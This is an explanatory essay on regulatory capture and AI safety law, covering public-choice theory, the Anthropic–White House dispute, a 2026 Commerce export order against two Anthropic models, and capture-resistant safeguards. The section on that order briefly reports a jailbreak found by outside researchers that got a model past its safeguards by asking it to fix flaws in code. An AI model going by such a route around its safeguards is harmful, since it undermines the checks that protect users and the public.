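# Designing AI rules to resist capture: sunset clauses, narrow mandates, disclosure and independent evaluators

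## What is regulatory capture, and why do critics expect it in AI safety rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or its rules come to favor the interests of the regulated industry over the public's. Economists developed the idea by studying airlines, trucking, oil and banking. Since 2023 it has also become one of the main arguments against laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes, such as large cyberattacks or the making of biological weapons. Those laws mostly concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten. Critics say that a regulator charged with restraining them will end up serving their interests or its own. Some advocates of safety rules answer that this depends on how legislatures write the rules.

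The critics' argument comes from public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, officials and firms pursue their own interests there as they do in markets. On that basis, James Buchanan, a founder of the field, preferred fixed rules to official discretion. Others asked who makes the effort to influence a regulator and what they gain from it.

### How an industry gets the rules it wants

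The economist Mancur Olson supplied the starting point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs each of a hundred million consumers two dollars a year and earns ten companies twenty million dollars each. No consumer will spend an afternoon fighting over two dollars, and each would benefit from repeal whether or not they helped win it, which is the free-rider problem. As Econlib points out, Olson thought groups could still succeed, but organizers had to find a way to reward the people who joined. Small groups manage this more easily, and Olson's *Collective Action* (2008) calls the usual result the "exploitation of the great by the small".

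George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned this into a theory in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He treated industries as buyers, and political parties as sellers, of the state's power to coerce. An industry with enough influence would rather control who may enter than receive a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. In return, it gives the party "votes and resources". Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed truckers fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to about 16,100 in 1958, although freight by truck grew enormously. His best example comes from the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed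 with the railroad.

Stigler's evidence is more mixed than his most famous claim, that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. When he tested the theory on the licensing of eleven occupations, over half of his regression coefficients were not significant. He also noticed that politics tends to favor the small firms within an industry. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got a quota of 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest got 3.8 percent, which doesn't easily support the claim that the biggest companies always win. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists "Stigler overclaims" first among the weaknesses of his article.

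Another economist, Sam Peltzman, has offered a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes. A safety rule can do good on balance and still impose costs on an industry that are easier for large firms to bear than small ones. Examples include the requirement to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the business. This is probably the version worth applying to AI, since it allows a rule to be both useful and anticompetitive.

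In Stigler's account, politicians knowingly trade favorable rules for industry support. In a technical field, regulators can also be captured without such a deal. They learn about the product from the companies that make it and hire from the same small pool of people, some of whom will later go back to industry (the "revolving door"). An official in that position can come to see every problem as the industry sees it.

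The last route to capture is a coalition of groups that want the same rule for different reasons. Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics. Many of them already knew it, and to his surprise, some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, bootleggers support them because they gain a day without legal competition, and officials are content because the laws are easy to administer. Yandle also gave up the assumption that regulators try to minimize society's costs. He concluded that they minimize their own costs of making mistakes, enforcing rules and annoying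 legislators.

### The case against AI safety rules

Critics who apply these ideas to AI tend to conflate three claims: that incumbents will use safety rules against rivals, that officials will expand their own power, and that safety advocates will give both groups a respectable justification. Each claim rests on different evidence, and a safeguard against one problem may do nothing about another.

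Critics mostly argue that capture would benefit incumbents. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote that "All agencies tend toward regulatory capture" in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published in 2023 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They thought the risk was highest where an agency writes rules for a single industry, because the agency and the industry share an interest in preventing disruption. Companies that help draft the first AI rules could raise their rivals' costs, and a new agency would most likely favor today's leading companies and constrain alternatives such as open-source models. Thierer summarized this concern with another speaker's line, "paperwork favors the powerful", in testimony to a House committee in 2025.

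A later R Street Institute essay explains why an established AI company might want regulation. Adjusted for quality, generative AI prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind. A company that fears losing its place might well prefer a regulated market to this one. It has already paid for lobbyists, while its would-be competitors have not yet founded their companies and have nobody in Washington. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, similarly warns that under a White House plan to vet models before release, Anthropic or OpenAI could absorb the cost of approval but a startup could not.

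The claim about officials does not depend on industry influence. AI has uses in every part of the economy, so an agency with power over all of them would become, in Thierer and Chilson's phrase, a "shadow legislator". Yandle's account of what regulators minimize also supports the claim. People will blame an official for approving a model that later does harm, but not for a useful model that never came out. This is a different failing from capture, though critics often call it capture too. The difference matters for design because keeping lobbyists away from an agency would not restrain the agency's own ambitions.

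R Street casts safety advocates as the Baptists and grants that many "are undoubtedly sincere". In its account, their warnings make it politically easier to pass a rule that would otherwise look like self-dealing, and their repeated meetings with legislators, who know little about the subject, teach those legislators to think of AI mainly as a source of harm. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle himself applied the idea to Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, in which the head of OpenAI asked for an agency that could license AI systems and revoke those licenses. Yandle wrote that the moral appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but that OpenAI also stood to help set the standards for everybody else.

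This pattern alone doesn't distinguish bad safety laws from good ones, because almost any safety law has sincere supporters and some company that can live with it. R Street holds that the opening for capture exists however large or small the risks are. That seems right, but whether the public should therefore do without the rule depends a great deal on the size of the risks. R Street would rather rely on "private ordering", in which standards bodies, insurers and rating agencies compete to offer credible assurances about AI models.

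These arguments became a public dispute in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that something was happening inside AI systems that their makers could neither fully explain nor predict (Clark, 2025, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*). He was "deeply afraid" of where the technology was going (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes his charge that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

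Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), pointing to SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its heavier duties, such as publishing their safety protocols, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Amodei wrote that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that damaging them "makes no sense for us". While the bill was pending, he had told a reporter, in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of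 stifling competition".

The exemption partly answers the charge that SB 53 overburdens startups with paperwork, but a company below the revenue threshold that develops a frontier model must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. The exemption does less to answer the rest of the critics' case, because a revenue threshold does not change what officials want. A critic can also reply that a company proposing the scope of a law that will regulate it has the kind of access that capture requires, even if it used that access this time to spare others.

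The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left the post, as Kahn (2026) describes in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The investor Gavin Baker criticized Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favor smaller ones. In his view, whether regulation protects incumbents "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Sacks then wrote that any agency for AI would be a "DMV", after the state offices that license American drivers. He warned that models would queue for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints. Kahn sided with Amodei, observing that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them.

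### What policy experts saw in 2024

Trucking and Sunday closing laws can suggest what to look for, and *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives an early account of what AI companies actually do in Washington. Under its definition, capture occurs only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This excludes bad policies that no company influenced and lobbying that leaves the public no worse off.

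Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview. Two of the 17 were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three with people from European Union think tanks, and one with someone from a British think tank. Nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models took part. Wei showed the interviewees a table of mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Six mechanisms each came up in at least seven interviews.

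| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works | Remedies in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame which problems and solutions officials discuss | Earlier access for groups outside industry; reporting and monitoring requirements |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby officials and meet them socially | Transparency requirements; stronger civil society groups |
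| Academic capture | 10 | Industry money, computing power and jobs shape research | Independent funding; access to computing power and data |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold or select what officials learn | As for agenda-setting |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to people of high technical or social standing | More varied backgrounds among policymakers; many interviewees saw little hope |
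| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence journalists and outlets | Transparency requirements; stronger civil society groups |

The numbers count how many experts mentioned each channel when shown a list, not how much influence it carries, and the sample was not random. The ranking is still suggestive. Experts most often mentioned channels involving ideas and information, and they singled out donations in only four interviews. They disagreed about the revolving door, which several expected to matter more once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI with nuclear power in the 1950s, when hardly any credible experts were both outside the industry and unwilling to join it after working in government.

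Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which fits poorly with the critics' case. Only three mentioned the use of policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers had no moat to build because they had not yet turned their products into a business. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. The other thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars, and this objection has held up better. Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured US AI policy. Wei and colleagues add that accusations of capture can be premature while a debate is still going on, and that companies sometimes make them out of self-interest.

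So people who warn of capture in AI can fear opposite outcomes. R Street fears rules too burdensome for small companies, while Wei's interviewees feared rules too weak to restrain large ones. Both outcomes fit the definition. A legislature that limits a regulator's powers to satisfy R Street may give the industry the weak regulator that the interviewees feared, and most of the safeguards advocates now propose carry that risk.

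Beyond the remedies in the table, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government, watchdogs, independent review of rules, and public advocates with a formal place in the process. They do not list expiry dates or narrow mandates. Most of their interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. They also name auditors and standards bodies among the possible targets of capture. This is a problem for private ordering, because an auditor that depends on fees from the industry has its own reasons to please it.

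### The advocates' answer

Some people who want AI safety rules accept most of this diagnosis. They agree that companies will lobby and that officials like power, and they think lawmakers should write laws on that assumption. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, addresses Thierer's libertarian argument by name. Their institute, LawAI, summarizes the alternative as avoiding overregulation in the short term while government quickly builds the institutions, information channels and legal authority it might need later. The Carnegie Endowment likewise thinks reducing uncertainty about the risks is perhaps the main task of a frontier AI regime for now.

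These safeguards are old. A sunset clause ends a law, agency or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so those who benefit from a bad rule have to win the legislature's support again. A review clause requires scheduled reviews of the law but leaves it in force. A narrow mandate limits a regulator to listed harms, types of company or powers, so it has fewer favors to trade and less room to grow. Disclosure rules require developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of their models. These rules can replace pre-approval, the official permission before training or release that Sacks compared to the DMV. Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test models or audit a developer's practices, which gives officials a source of information other than the developer. Some recent US bills would have government license them as independent verification organizations, or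 IVOs.

A handful of laws and bills, and one government office, matter most for judging these devices:

- SB 1047 was California's first attempt at a frontier safety law, in 2024. Anthropic gave an amended version cautious support after helping to influence the changes, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
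- SB 53, the California law of 2025 that Amodei cited against Sacks, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols.
- New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the other two state measures on frontier AI that recur in the federal debate.
- The European Union's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models and gives an AI Office a continuing role in supervising them.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. OpenAI asked Congress to strengthen it in a framework of June 2026, which Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes. The same framework would copy the three states' measures into federal law and then bar the states from legislating, a step that lawyers call preemption.
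- The Great American AI Act is a federal bill that would also preempt state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework for frontier safety that anyone has yet proposed, and thinks that its preemption clause makes it worse than nothing as written.

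## Why did James Buchanan prefer rules to official discretion?

Most of the safeguards that AI safety advocates propose limit what officials may do, and James Buchanan spent much of his career arguing for such limits. In *Three Amendments* (Cato Unbound, 2005), he wrote that people who dislike what politics produces tend to call for different policies or politicians, when they would do better to examine the rules under which politicians act.

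In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) distinguish choosing a rule from acting within one. In their example, poker players choose between stud and draw before the first deal, then decide in each hand whether to fold. In politics, a single act can do both. Where the law allows people to burn brush on their own land, a landowner who does so is acting within the rules. A legislature that bans burning by majority vote changes the landowner's rules while acting within its own. Buchanan cared most about the rules that bind legislatures and officials.

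To explain why anyone would agree to be bound by rules, Brennan and Buchanan begin with the prisoners' dilemma. Two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 6, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 6. A rule requiring cooperation can get them each 6, but somebody has to enforce it because each would still gain by breaking it.

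Rules also make other people predictable. Drivers with different destinations all need to know which side of the road others will use, and almost any rule is better than none. Similarly, a company deciding whether to release an AI model can adapt to many rules, but it can't plan around a judgment that an official has yet to make.

These arguments do not justify every existing rule. Brennan and Buchanan point out that a country can settle by custom on driving on the left even if everyone would be better off on the right. People choose rules more fairly when they do not know how the rules will affect them, but companies lobbying over an AI bill usually know how it will affect them.

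### How many people should have to agree?

Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), describe two costs that a person bears when a group makes decisions. External costs come from other people's actions, including collective decisions that go against the person. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, treats both as functions of N_a, the number of people who must agree before a group of N can act. Person i should then prefer the rule that minimizes the sum:

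C_i(N_a) + D_i(N_a)

Here C_i is the external cost and D_i is the decision-making cost. C_i falls as more people must agree and reaches zero at unanimity, since nobody consents to being harmed. D_i rises, slowly at first and then steeply. When a proposal needs only a few supporters, the organizers can replace one who asks too much. Near unanimity, they can't replace anyone, so every holdout has a reason to demand most of the gain. Under the best rule, requiring one more person's consent would raise decision-making costs by as much as it lowers external costs.

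Suppose any resident of a town can order repairs to their own street and charge them to the property tax. Everyone orders too many, because each pays only a small part of the bill. A single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less, but the taxpayer would still have no way to stop a bad decision. Another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, concedes that leaving decisions to one person takes the least time and effort, and that there is therefore some truth in the belief that dictatorships are efficient. An official with discretion can likewise act quickly, but the people who bear the consequences may have had no say.

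The best share of people to require for approval depends on the kind of decision. A person facing the loss of an established right will want something close to a veto. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning, where a town may need the consent of nearly all the neighbors before it changes the permitted use of a plot. People can accept a less demanding rule for policing or fire prevention, where almost everyone expects to gain from acting together. For AI, this suggests that an order withdrawing a model already on sale should be harder to approve than a requirement to publish a report.

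The model can favor government action, because private actors impose external costs too, such as smoke from a factory. Buchanan and Tullock compare leaving individuals alone, letting them make voluntary agreements, and having government act, and they would have a rational person choose whichever has the lowest costs. R Street's "private ordering" is a version of the voluntary option. Its weakness, in these terms, is that the victims of a large cyberattack have no contract with the developer or its auditor and are far too numerous to negotiate one. Whether government action would have lower costs still depends on how large the risks are and how badly officials would behave, and the model doesn't estimate either.

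### Designing for knaves

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book, Brennan and Buchanan argue that rules should be written on the assumption that officials will behave badly. They give the example of a man who hires a builder. He checks the builder's reputation and would not sign with anyone he distrusted, but he has his lawyer draft the contract as if the builder will cheat him at every opportunity, because the contract exists to cover that case. They cite David Hume's advice that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave".

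Brennan and Buchanan also have a mathematical argument for leaning toward pessimism. Suppose half of all monopolists hold their output ten units below the competitive level to raise prices, while the other half, out of public spirit, do not restrict it. With a straight demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall. If we measure the loss as that square, the average shortfall of five suggests a loss of 25, but the actual average loss is 50, because half the monopolists cause a loss of 100 and the rest cause none. Someone who plans for the average monopolist will underestimate the damage by half, because the worst ones do disproportionate harm. Brennan and Buchanan expect the same of officials, and they add that power attracts the people who most want to use it.

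The argument also applies to companies, because Brennan and Buchanan insist on using the same model of behavior for markets and politics. A critic who assumes that officials are self-interested must therefore assume the same of AI developers. Critics of AI safety laws often apply the argument only to officials. If one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe that several careful ones could not undo, pessimism about developers is at least as reasonable as pessimism about regulators.

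*Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, an article in *Constitutional Political Economy*, contends that all the existing defenses of assuming self-interest fail, including the argument from increasing costs. Brennan and Buchanan concede that their assumption favors giving officials less discretion, and that its realism therefore matters. Their claim that bad officials do disproportionate harm seems plausible for officials who can shut down a product or a company, but it is less obvious for a body that mostly tests models and writes reports.

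### Can a law for ten companies treat everyone alike?

Buchanan's other main requirement was generality, the principle that government should treat people alike instead of favoring or burdening chosen groups. Buchanan and Congleton defended it in *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998) as efficient as well as fair. When a majority can discriminate, people have a reason to form coalitions at the expense of whoever is left out. But if the majority has to treat everyone the same way, most of that effort and much of the lobbying become pointless.

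In his Cato Unbound essay, Buchanan wrote that generality clearly rules out programs that pick people by occupation, industry or activity. He was discussing government spending, but the same reasoning applies to burdens. Frontier AI laws seem to fail this test badly, since SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold limits its heavier duties to a handful of companies. But applied that strictly, the test would also rule out special safety rules for airlines and drug makers.

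The same essay contains a milder test, under which Buchanan thought pensions for the elderly might be acceptable because everyone grows old and nobody can change their age to qualify. Econlib gives a similar test for laws that restrict people, which should be knowable in advance and should not name the people they restrict. A revenue threshold does fairly well on these tests because it names no company and any company could grow into it. But a company can limit its growth or reorganize to stay below the threshold, whereas nobody can control their age.

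Anthony de Jasay, a liberal and an anarchist, thought the principle unworkable because equal treatment by one measure is unequal by another. Econlib gives the example of Medicare, the US health program for the elderly, where equal premiums and benefits disadvantage men because they die younger on average. Econlib's *The State Power to Discriminate* applies the objection to subsidies that are open to every university but not to think tanks. Similarly, SB 53 gives a company with $499 million in revenue lighter duties than one with $501 million, even if their models are equally dangerous. On this view, the exemption that Amodei cited in Anthropic's defense is also a form of discrimination.

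The best answer is probably to base a law's coverage on the harm it is meant to prevent. One chapter of *Politics by Principle, Not Interest* ties generality to market outcomes in settings without public goods or externalities, and a catastrophe that falls on bystanders is an externality. A law that covers every model with a certain dangerous capability treats like cases alike, even if only six models qualify this year. Revenue is a poor guide to capability, and computing power is a better one, though thresholds based on it go out of date.

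Buchanan would probably have rejected most AI safety laws, even general ones, though some of their advocates use his ideas. He proposed a constitutional amendment that would have stopped Congress from dictating the terms of voluntary exchanges, and wrote that the regulatory state "has not worked".

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a license to export or transfer its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

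The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that researchers at Amazon had found the method. According to Anthropic, the method consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic also said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. Anthropic had an incentive to describe the problem as small, and outsiders had no official account to compare with its own.

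The legal authority was most likely a 2018 export-control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The statute allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Commerce often uses these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never issued one this broad. Just Security could not tell why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected political targeting, because the Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February.

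The standoff lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce first authorized release to specific trusted partners, and that Lutnick wrote again on June 30 to end the license requirement. By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned on July 1. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called this a "fragile truce".

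Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Congress had passed no law requiring approval of AI models, but Anthropic needed it for those 18 days. An official had used a broad older power to create a licensing system in an afternoon, which is a problem for critics who hope to avoid an AI licensing agency by passing no statute.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, drew a similar lesson. It described the June events as an informal, ad hoc evaluation and contrasted them with published rules under which a company that completes a checklist knows it can release its model. Cato therefore saw some value in the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish safety reports and have outside auditors check them. It thought light regulation could help innovation here by replacing a less predictable process. It also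 hoped independent auditors would make it harder for a government to use unfounded safety claims against companies it disliked.

Anthropic wanted a statute too, but a stronger one. It repeated its position that government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Buchanan's argument for rules bears on how government should use that power and only indirectly on whether it should have it, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

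### What a statute could have required

A legislature that accepted Buchanan's reasoning could still create a power to stop dangerous models and attach several conditions to that power. The June directive shows what each condition might change.

The statute would contain a closed list of the dangers that justify an order, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and officials could not act on any others. The Commerce Department would have had to say which danger it meant. But if Just Security is right about the department's authority, it was already limited to weapons of mass destruction, and because its letter was secret, the public could not check that it had stayed within that limit.

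Before acting, the official would have to issue written findings that set out the evidence, with any sensitive details removed from the public version. Anthropic could then have answered a specific claim, and other developers could have checked their own models for the same fault. Written findings also make favoritism easier to see.

A product that needs a license stays off the market until an official approves it, and the fear of mistakes that Yandle described gives the official a reason to wait. If government must instead prove its case against a model, the model stays available if officials do nothing. The drawback is serious, because the developer usually holds the best evidence. A legislature that shifts the burden of proof to government also needs to give officials a way to obtain that evidence.

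In the terms of *The Calculus of Consent*, court review adds a judge to the people who must agree to a decision. This slows the decision and makes a bad one less likely. How much less likely depends on whether judges are willing to question officials about national security and about technology that few judges understand.

Each order would expire after a set number of days unless the official justified it again. The June directive, by contrast, ended when Lutnick decided to end it.

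Generality would also require an order to cover every model with the same capability, a condition that might have mattered more than any of these. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, Commerce would have had to restrict OpenAI as well or leave both companies alone. Anthropic argued that applying the June standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. An official who expected that result would have wanted much better evidence before signing. A rule of equal treatment can restrain officials this way even if nobody goes to court.

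### When the rule does not fit the case

All of this assumes that legislators can describe the danger in advance, which Brennan and Buchanan admit isn't always possible. Their example is a balanced-budget rule, which would stop reckless borrowing but might also prevent capable politicians from steadying the economy in a crisis. This is harder for AI, because a legislature has to list the dangers before anyone has built the models. A law that covered only weapons and cyberattacks could leave officials powerless against a system that caused mass harm in some other way without being asked to.

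Buchanan and Tullock also account for delay, counting the agreements that people never reach among the costs of decision-making. If a model were helping strangers attack hospitals, a month of hearings could do far more harm than a mistaken order. The June letter took effect the same day, and if the jailbreak had been as bad as the government apparently feared, many people would have been glad that it did.

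Buchanan responded by allowing for exceptions. His proposed budget amendment let Congress run a deficit if three-fourths of the House and three-fourths of the Senate separately agreed, which he expected to happen in major wars and natural disasters. The amendment leaves Congress to decide what counts as a disaster, but requires majorities large enough that Congress would not make that decision every year.

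An AI statute could limit discretion in the same way, but approval would probably have to come after the action, since a supermajority is too slow for an emergency. One official could immediately issue an order against a danger that the law had not listed. The order would stay in force only if written findings followed within days and a court agreed within weeks. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, addresses this problem in a section on emergency orders.

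Bounded discretion also has weaknesses. The official who wants the power usually decides whether there is an emergency, and can issue a new order when the old one lapses. Even a short time limit can come too late to prevent damage. A 30-day limit would not have affected the June directive, which lasted 18 days. An early deadline for findings, or the requirement to treat similar models alike, would have done more.

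### Agencies and the president

Congress has traditionally also restrained officials' discretion by giving power to commissions whose members the president cannot easily dismiss. On June 29, 2026, the day before Lutnick withdrew the Anthropic directive, the Supreme Court removed most of those members' protection from dismissal.

Trump v. Slaughter began in March 2025, when President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Since 1914 the law had allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains. Slaughter was accused of none of these and was told only that keeping her in office was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.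 The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional. It overruled Humphrey's Executor, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction, according to Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The ruling extends well beyond one commission to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, as Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) notes, so a president can dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. But in Trump v. Cook, decided the same day, the Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

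A federal AI commission that licensed models, issued orders or brought enforcement cases would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could still give it several members with fixed terms, but a president who disliked its decisions could replace them. Lawmakers would have trouble arguing that such a body resembled a central bank. CAISI never had such independence, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June letter.

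Ending regulators' protection from dismissal may weaken safeguards against industry influence less than it seems. The Civil Aeronautics Board was independent and still shielded established airlines. Protection from dismissal mainly guarded regulators against the White House, and the suspicion of political targeting in June shows why an AI company might want that. Congress can no longer expect to provide this protection by choosing who runs the agency, but it can still limit what the agency may do, require it to give reasons, and let courts overturn its orders. It can also place some of the checking outside government.

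## When does limiting a regulator's power prevent capture?

Buchanan's case for limits starts from a general suspicion of officials, which gives a legislature little help in deciding which powers to limit or by how much. In the late 1980s, economists began to model capture as a trade between a company and an official, to study what would make the trade unprofitable. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988, published as a journal article in 1991) set out the model that others later extended.

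### A legislature, an agency and a firm

The firm in the model is a monopoly, such as an electric utility, whose costs may be low or high. The firm knows its costs, but the legislature lacks the time and expertise to find them out, so it relies on an agency. The agency looks for proof of the firm's costs but doesn't always find it. It cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it found and report that the search failed.

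Suppose a high-cost utility needs $1 billion a year to supply a city and a low-cost one needs $900 million. A legislature that can't tell them apart has to pay $1 billion, because the city needs electricity either way. A low-cost utility then keeps an extra $100 million. If the agency proves that costs are low, the legislature pays only $900 million, so a low-cost utility would pay to keep that proof hidden.

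Laffont and Tirole thought cash bribes were feasible but uncommon. The favors they had in mind were later jobs, friendships, a company's decision not to criticize the agency in public, and campaign money for politicians with influence over the agency. These favors are usually worth less to the official than they cost the firm, partly because of the legal risk and partly because most people would rather have cash than a dinner of the same price.

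The legislature can respond by changing the contract. Suppose it repays the utility's costs and lets the utility keep 40 cents of every dollar by which those costs fall below $1 billion. A low-cost utility now gains only $40 million from the agency's silence. But its managers also keep only 40 cents of each further dollar they save, so they will not make an improvement that takes 50 cents' worth of effort per dollar saved. In the full model, the legislature can confine this waste to high-cost firms, which cut costs less, produce less and charge more than they otherwise would. The public bears this loss even if nobody offers a favor. The low-cost firm also ends up with less than it would if it could not offer favors.

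### When does silence pay?

A simplified version of Laffont and Tirole's condition has three terms. Let S be what the firm loses if the fact comes out, k the value to the official of each dollar the firm spends on favors, and R what the official gains by honesty, such as a bonus or a promotion. The firm will spend at most S, and the official values that spending at k times S. Silence pays both sides when

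kS > R

With S = $100 million, k = 0.1 and R = $5 million, the firm can offer the official favors worth up to $10 million. That is more than the $5 million the official gains by being honest, so capture succeeds. If the legislature cuts S to $40 million, the firm can offer favors worth at most $4 million, and the official reports the fact.

Sharing the proof with more people also helps prevent capture. The firm has to spend $50 million to silence each official, because every $10 it spends is worth only $1 to the official. If three separate people hold the same proof and any of them can reveal it, the firm has to spend $150 million to protect $100 million.

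| Safeguard | Term it changes | Where capture stops, with the other terms unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow powers | Lower S | S below $50 million |
| Rules on gifts and later jobs | Lower k | k below 0.05 |
| Rewards for reporting, penalties for hiding | Higher R | R above $10 million |
| Disclosure and extra evaluators | More holders of the fact | Three holders (with two, the firm breaks even) |

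In AI, the fact might be a test result showing that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. If the agency can block the model's release, S is everything the developer would have earned from the model while it was blocked. If the agency can only publish the result, S is probably smaller. A law that covers only a few listed harms gives officials fewer occasions to trade favors, but the power to block a model is still worth as much on each occasion.

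Narrow powers will probably not be enough for the largest developers. At the $65 billion a year that Kahn cites, Anthropic takes in $50 million in about seven hours. An order against one model would put only part of that revenue at risk, but even a short delay could easily cost more than the example's $50 million threshold.

Cutting an agency's powers may also reduce R. An official who expects nothing to follow from a report has less reason to make it and will get less credit for it. If S falls from $100 million to $40 million and R falls in proportion, from $5 million to $2 million, the firm can offer favors worth $4 million, which is more than R, so capture is worthwhile again. A legislature that narrows an agency's powers should therefore find another way to reward officials who find problems. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature pays the agency more when it produces proof.

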